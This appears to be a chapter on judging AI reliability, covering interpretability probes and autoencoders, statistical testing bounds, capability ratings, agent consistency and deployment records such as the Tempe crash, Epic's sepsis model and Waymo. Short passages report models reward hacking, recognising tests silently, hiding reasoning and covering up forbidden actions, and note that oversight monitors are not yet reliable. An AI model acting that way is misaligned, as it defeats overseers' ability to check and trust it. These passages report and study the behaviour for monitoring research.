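Researchers may be able to use attribution graphs without understanding them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise wrong steps in a model's reasoning from the structure of each step's graph. The structure was highly predictive of errors, but the signs of an error were specific to each kind of task, so a classifier trained on one kind may not work on another.

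### Simple probes

Researchers who know what they are looking for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They fit the weights to labelled examples, such as prompts marked as harmful or harmless. A probe for one layer of Gemma-2-2B has only 2,305 parameters.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes did better on prompts that differed from the training examples. Autoencoders might have been expected to help with such prompts, because a probe can learn accidental properties of its examples, whereas an autoencoder feature that stands for harmful intent should also apply to new kinds of prompt. After these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders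 a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Simple methods achieved results similar to those of autoencoders in finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, where autoencoders had seemed promising. The paper says autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that some future version may be useful even if current ones are not.

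The best defense of autoencoders is that they might reveal features nobody thought to look for, because they need no labeled examples. With a probe, someone has to choose what it will detect and label examples of it. Finding unexpected features would matter to an engineer trying to discover unknown kinds of failure, but the tests of harmful intent didn't measure this ability.

Single neurons are also an alternative to autoencoders for making unexpected findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, despite superposition. Using them requires no extra training or labels. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also helped an auditor find hidden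 behaviours in models given further training.

Probes take little enough computation to run while a model works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when an AI agent is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating.

### Plausible features from random networks

A more basic objection is that an autoencoder's features may look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature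 was active.

In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones, although the random models were useless at predicting text. When the researchers replaced each token's input with new random noise every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. Much of the score must therefore come from the text. If a random network produces similar activations each time "serendipitous" appears, an autoencoder can find a feature for that word.

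Features from random models, however, tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learning, and that an autoencoder may correctly describe the simple things a random network does. They argue that an average interpretability score can't be used to distinguish these cases.

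Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was random and either stayed fixed or could change only slightly. The restricted versions scored close to the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). However, in the least restricted version, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, so some real learning was still possible.

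Their other experiment avoids that difficulty because the correct answer was known. They made artificial activations by combining 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is a serious weakness for an engineer, because a rare failure may involve a rare feature. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than these.

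Defenders of the method can point to interventions, in which researchers change a model's features and check the effect on its output. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude completed it with "Sacramento". Replacing features that merely looked plausible would be unlikely to have that effect.

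Interventions can also show that a feature's label is misleading. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both appear to represent green and are both active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other, which affects the colour codes used in web pages, doesn't change the answer. Looking at which later features each one influences helps distinguish them. In a small test, this information made a language model somewhat better at picking the feature that would change an answer, but the model still often ranked the wrong one first.

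### How similar different models are

Interpreting a model takes a great deal of work, and researchers could do less of it if findings about one model carried over to others. Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave some reason to hope for this in 2024, when they argued that networks trained on different data, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text, are converging on a shared representation of the world.

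Huh and colleagues used pictures and their captions to test whether vision models and language models represent things similarly. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption in a language model. The score was the fraction of the ten that matched. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance among 1,000 pictures but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers left open how to interpret this result.

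Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that how much networks' representations appear to converge depends on the measure. Many measures of similarity rise when networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks have nothing more in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs to find the score that chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

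Common neighbours might let researchers reuse some labels from one model when studying another. They help less with predicting errors, because even the 50 retrained image classifiers described earlier disagreed about many ordinary photographs. An engineer would still have to examine the model in use.

### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features.

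The descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal, for instance, a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool showed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Those checks matter because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose an activation represents a letter from a doctor, and the description adds that the doctor works in Boston. If the second copy has learned to ignore such details, training won't penalize the invented one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online critique, objects that these tools can make up the thoughts they are supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement.

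Another tool, the Jacobian lens, gives single words rather than sentences. It measures how small changes in a model's activations affect what comes later, averages these effects over many positions in text, and uses the average to read out the concepts held at an intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens and improve it. The improved version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, partly because it discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. As with written descriptions, someone who sees a word in the output still needs evidence that the model used the concept to reach its answer.

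### The laboratories change their aims

By the end of 2026, two leading groups had moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and judges methods by measured results.

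In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't recognise that it was being tested. Adding a suitable direction to its activations, a method called steering, worked better than more complicated methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

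The Anthropic team that produced the attribution graphs also changed direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier.

The need to read models has also become more pressing. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use, based on tools that translate activations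 into text. Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Some researchers think the change of aims is a mistake. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can rarely foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its results within ten years. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple alternatives on a practical task, researchers will keep the methods that do, whether or not those methods help anyone understand a model.

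### The case for full understanding

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that to understand a network more fully, researchers would have to divide it into suitable parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. All three steps have unsolved problems. Sparse autoencoders, for example, lose part of the computation and assume that features are directions in activation space, which may not always be true. On this view, the poor results from sparse autoencoders are a reason to look for better ways of dividing a network, such as the weight-based methods described earlier, and don't show that a fuller understanding is impossible.

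Nanda and Lindsey are among the paper's many authors, so the disagreement is mostly about what researchers can achieve soon. As models become more capable, researchers have less time for long-term work, but these models may also speed up that work, since AI systems can already label features and help with audits.

Probes and monitors are limited in how well they can predict where a model will fail. A probe for harmful intent or cheating depends on examples of the problem, so it may miss a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. Tools that translate activations into text need no such examples, but they describe one activation at a time, after the model has received the input. An engineer who fully understood the mechanism could work out in advance which inputs would cause errors. Gao and colleagues did this for the circuit that counts brackets, but in a small model with nearly all its weights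 set to zero.

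## Testing on samples and predicting which inputs will fail

Developers learn about most of a model's mistakes by running it on examples. Testing requires no theory of how the model works, and it measures the same network that people will use, but it covers only the examples tested. What an engineer can conclude about other inputs depends on the size of the sample and whether the failures follow a pattern that someone can describe.

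### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model passes n independent tests and fails none. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent ceiling on p is the value that would make this probability only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, because some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above about 3 per cent.

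If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the ceiling on its failure rate is 0.03 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points for the same number of tests, 40 times as much, because it allows for any error rate and is loose for models that rarely fail. Even at a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, a service that answers a million questions a day would get 300 wrong. One failure in the test raises the ceiling to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the developer retrains the model to correct a failure, the earlier passes no longer count, since the new network may fail on other inputs.

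Like the earlier bounds, this ceiling applies only to an average. If 500 of the 10,000 were foggy photographs, the ceiling for fog is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the test, and the model could fail on it every time.

The calculation also assumes that the test examples played no part in building the model. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that, strictly speaking, a developer can therefore use a test set only once. Developers have compared models on the best-known public benchmarks for years, and some of the questions may be in the training data.

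### One failure in a billion hours

Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

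Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input was 98 per cent after one repair and 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough. But the last of those faults would show up only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and at ten inputs a second the programmers would need more than 300,000 years to find it.

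The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, at least two versions will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. There is even less reason to expect independence from neural networks trained on the same data, because a condition missing from the data is missing for all of them.

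Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about complex software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). By the time of their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), computers were fast enough to simulate very long periods of operation. They observed that the doubt is then about the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. For a vision system, engineers would have to show that the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough.

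How much testing can show about a system's reliability depends on how much evidence engineers can feasibly collect. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, though other authors have credited them with one. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. A year without failure is therefore good evidence about the next few weeks but not about the next thousand years.

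Ordinary software doesn't meet these targets through testing either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Standards also prescribe methods for writing and checking the code. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, and that the industry has collected little evidence of how well it works. But these methods do give inspectors written requirements and readable code to examine. Inspectors can't examine a network's weights the way they examine code, so testing has to supply more of the evidence.

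### Errors per image and failures per hour

The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards allow for critical subsystems. They call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The 5 per cent is a rate per image, while targets as strict as 10⁻⁹ are usually rates per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If every wrong label counted as a failure, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow an error rate of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, so the gap would be much wider than it first appears.

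However, most wrong labels don't cause an accident. A car might fail to brake only if its vision system missed a pedestrian in all ten images taken during one second. If the errors were independent, an error rate of 5 per cent would produce this about once in three billion hours, which would meet the target. But errors in successive images are not independent, because whatever hid the pedestrian in the first image is usually still there in the tenth. To convert one unit into the other, an engineer has to know how errors cluster, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

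### Testing one region at a time

If engineers can divide the inputs into regions and measure the success rate in each, they can predict performance for a new mix of conditions. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, use the formula

predicted success = sum over regions of (share of future inputs in the region × success rate there)

The earlier classifier of road photographs was right 60 per cent of the time in fog and 98.9 per cent in clear weather. For a new road where a quarter of the photographs are foggy, the formula predicts 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 98.9, or about 89 per cent. Weather records can supply the shares of foggy and clear photographs, so nobody has to label photographs from the new road, as long as its fog looks like the fog in the test.

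O'Brien and colleagues tried this with a network that moves a simulated robot towards a goal while avoiding an obstacle. They described each situation by the obstacle's speed, the time it started moving and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 tests, the robot succeeded 90.35 per cent of the time, fell short of the goal without harm 4.18 per cent of the time and hit the obstacle 5.47 per cent of the time. The robot fell short only when the obstacle moved at 0.8 inches per second or less, because it had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass. It hit the obstacle only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

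These boundaries amount to a performance envelope, found by testing alone. After dividing the situations into 1,000 regions, O'Brien and colleagues accurately predicted the rates of success and of both kinds of failure under quite different conditions. They also used the harmful failures they found to design a safeguard, which in one example reduced such failures by a factor of 700.

The method worked because three known numbers determined the outcome. Dividing each number's range into ten steps gives 1,000 regions, and every region needs at least one test. With ten numbers, there would be ten billion regions. When the inputs are images, two photographs can share the same description, such as "tree in the rain", and still get different results. O'Brien and colleagues left such cases to future work.

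### Accuracy when the data change

Theory doesn't guarantee that the model with the best test score will also do best under other conditions. Grote and colleagues explain that research on changing data therefore relies on experiments, and that data can change for many reasons. For example, the early symptoms of COVID-19 became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated, and a model's own predictions can change what people do.

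Experiments have often found that a model's test score helps predict its accuracy on new data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of ImageNet photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but their ranking generally stayed similar. John Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 across many models and several kinds of data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. When they plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the old, using a suitable scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. A developer can use such a line to estimate another model's accuracy on the new data from its ordinary test score.

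Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that the labels may not be necessary. Where accuracy follows a line, the share of inputs on which two networks agree tends to follow almost the same line, and researchers can measure agreement on unlabelled photographs.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. Damien Teney and colleagues later showed that the relationship can reverse on some real datasets, with models that have better ordinary scores doing worse on the new data. This can happen when a model improves its score by relying on a clue that no longer works in the new data. For example, the earlier system that relied on snow to recognise bears would do worse in summer.

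Even a line that fits well predicts the same accuracy on new data for models with the same ordinary score. For the 50 retrained ImageNet classifiers described earlier, it would miss the wide differences in accuracy on pixelated images. The line also predicts only average accuracy on the new data, and the developer has to test some models on those data before drawing it.

### Whether easy questions are safe

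If language models failed only on questions that people find hard, users could rely on them for easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail in this way, using 32 models from three families, the most capable of which was GPT-4. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and reformatting information. The researchers used a survey to score each item from 0 to 100 by how many people they expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97.

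The models were less accurate on items that people find harder, so people's expectations were useful on average. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4 on the easier science questions, where it was almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest items.

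Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model avoided a question, for example by saying it didn't know. The early models often produced text that wasn't an answer at all. Later ones nearly always answered, and many of their additional answers were wrong but plausible. Models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often. In a second survey, people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. Such mistakes were rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

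In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was. Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages from the 2024 study are out of date. The study still shows that average accuracy can rise without models improving first on easy questions, so developers have to check those questions separately for each new model.

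### Rating what a question demands

A single difficulty scale doesn't show why a question is hard, which may be because it needs a long calculation or an obscure fact. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written instructions for each scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

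The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, provided that the question's other demands are no higher. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. It got 90.5 per cent right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose typical questions have levels of 2 and 1 on those scales. It got 13.3 per cent right on the hard part of OlymMATH, whose questions are drawn from mathematical olympiads and have levels around 4 and sometimes 5.

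To predict individual results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the ratings and on each model's record of successes. Given the ratings of a new question, the program estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly, without running the model. They measured how well the program ranks questions with a score usually called AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. The score is 0.5 for a program that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

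| Questions used for the test | Ranking score | Average gap between predicted and actual success |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained to predict success from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.79 on new ones. The ratings apparently carry over better to new tasks because they describe a question's demands rather than its wording.

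This is clearly better than using average accuracy, which gives every question the same chance of success and so has a ranking score of 0.5, but it is still far from a reliable way to tell whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and the program's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With a ranking score of 0.84, an engineer would have to discard about 48 of the 80 right answers to screen out 19 of the 20 wrong ones. With a ranking score of 0.75, the engineer would have to discard about 60 right answers.

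The ratings also depend on what people thought to include. The 18 scales cover only text, and Zhou and colleagues say the scales omit some abilities, such as navigation. The benchmarks also contain few good questions at the highest levels. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Newer models will need harder questions, because the program has few failures to learn from when a model passes nearly everything.

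### Confidence and guessing

A model's own confidence may be a more direct guide to whether its answer is right. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. The classifier of road photographs would be perfectly calibrated on its test if it reported 97 per cent confidence for every image, but this would not help a driver find the 30 errors.

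Developers can often correct a model that is too confident. In one common method, temperature scaling, they divide the scores behind its probabilities by a single number. If a model gives two labels scores of 4 and 0, its confidence in the first is 98 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces this to 88 per cent. The National Academies point out that a correction with so few parameters needs little data, but must suit the conditions in which people use the model. A car can keep adjusting its predictions of where pedestrians will walk because the outcomes are known within seconds, whereas the outcomes for a system that predicts disease may not be known for years.

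A language model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on the firm's AA-Omniscience test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

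The older models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024 had moved towards answering everything. This isn't inevitable, since the highest of the four rates that Artificial Analysis measured, 59 per cent, is about 15 times the lowest. But a user needs to know how many questions a model can answer correctly as well as how often it guesses at the rest. Suppose one model can correctly answer 80 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest. It gives about 12 wrong answers, so 87 per cent of its answers are right. A second model that can correctly answer 50 and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest gives five or six wrong answers, so 90 per cent of its answers are right. The second model's answers are slightly more dependable, although it leaves far more questions unanswered.

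### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. This matters especially for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Suppose two agents each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same 80 tasks out of 100, while the other has an 80 per cent chance on every task. If each attempts every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on 80 per cent of the tasks and the second on about 17 per cent. An engineer could try to learn which tasks the first agent can do, but no list of tasks would separate the second agent's successes from its failures.

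Shunyu Yao and colleagues measured this in 2024 with simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Agents have since improved greatly, but their consistency may have improved less. Early in 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and measured whether they gave consistent results, withstood small changes to the task, failed predictably and avoided severe errors. They found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly.

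High reliability is harder to reach on long tasks. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a person. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task, under this model it has a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about seven minutes. Ord found that the model roughly fitted the available data. Agents that can notice and correct their own mistakes may do better than the model predicts.

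### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only the number of passes, so it can't help with failures too rare to appear in any practical test. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2025 that developers can learn more by measuring how close the model came to failing.

For each query, a language model has some probability of producing a harmful output, even if it doesn't produce one during the test. When the output is a specified piece of text, developers can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in the text. Jones and colleagues looked at the queries with the highest probabilities and found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

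Suppose the highest probability of a harmful output is 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the rule that Jones and colleagues used, it shrinks by another third with each further hundredfold increase in queries. The expected maximum is about 10⁻⁴ among a million queries and about one in 460 among 100 million. A test of 10,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful output, but the probabilities measured in it could be used to predict that a much larger set would include a query that produces one fairly often.

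Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they may be too low if users start asking in new ways or deliberately search for weaknesses. Developers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure.

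## The record of systems in use

A system in use receives inputs that nobody chose for a test, so its record can show failures that testers missed. The record can also be good evidence that the system works, even when nobody can explain how.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's own record of how it had classified her:

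| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
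| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time its label for her changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

Uber's car had enough room to stop when its radar first detected the pedestrian, about 108 metres away. It was travelling at about 20 metres a second and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It still had enough room when it first classified her as a bicycle, about 48 metres away. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. The software then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms.

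Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in the company's records involved hitting a pedestrian. Even 50,000 trips without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about one in 17,000 trips, and would show little about an event as unusual as someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk.

The crash had causes besides the perception system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also cites Uber's poor safety culture. Some of the technical faults were in rules that people had written, such as the one for discarding earlier positions. An engineer could have found that rule by reading the design, and Uber changed it after the crash.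 But reading the weights of a learned classifier wouldn't show which people it will label as vehicles.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was developed from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

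*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC, the ranking score used in the previous section, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for 18 per cent of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight to find one case.

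Some of this gap comes from disagreement about what to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as an input, it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which does not help the doctor.

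Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools were also less accurate in real hospitals than Epic had reported, and that their accuracy varied widely.

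The first version of Epic's model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies a patient's data by fixed coefficients, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic kept the model proprietary, but its form was about as simple as the straight line that predicted students' grades, so unreadable weights can't explain the model's failure.

The second version, released in 2022, is harder to interpret because it combines many decision trees, but each hospital can tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.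 At those settings, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false.

Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the tuning at once, so the comparison can't show which change helped most. All four health systems had tuned the model, so it's unclear how well it works at a hospital that hasn't. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

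### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
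| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that US regulators require. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo drives, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that covers 56.7 million miles.

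The largest correction to the human rate is for injury crashes not reported to the police, which regulators estimate at 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Other differences are harder to correct. The benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic rather than with a careful driver.

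Waymo's injury rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas, although the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This consistency is the most useful evidence for predicting the rate in a new city. A sixth city with similar streets and weather would probably have a similar rate. However, none of the five areas gets much snow, so their record is a poor guide to how Waymo would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

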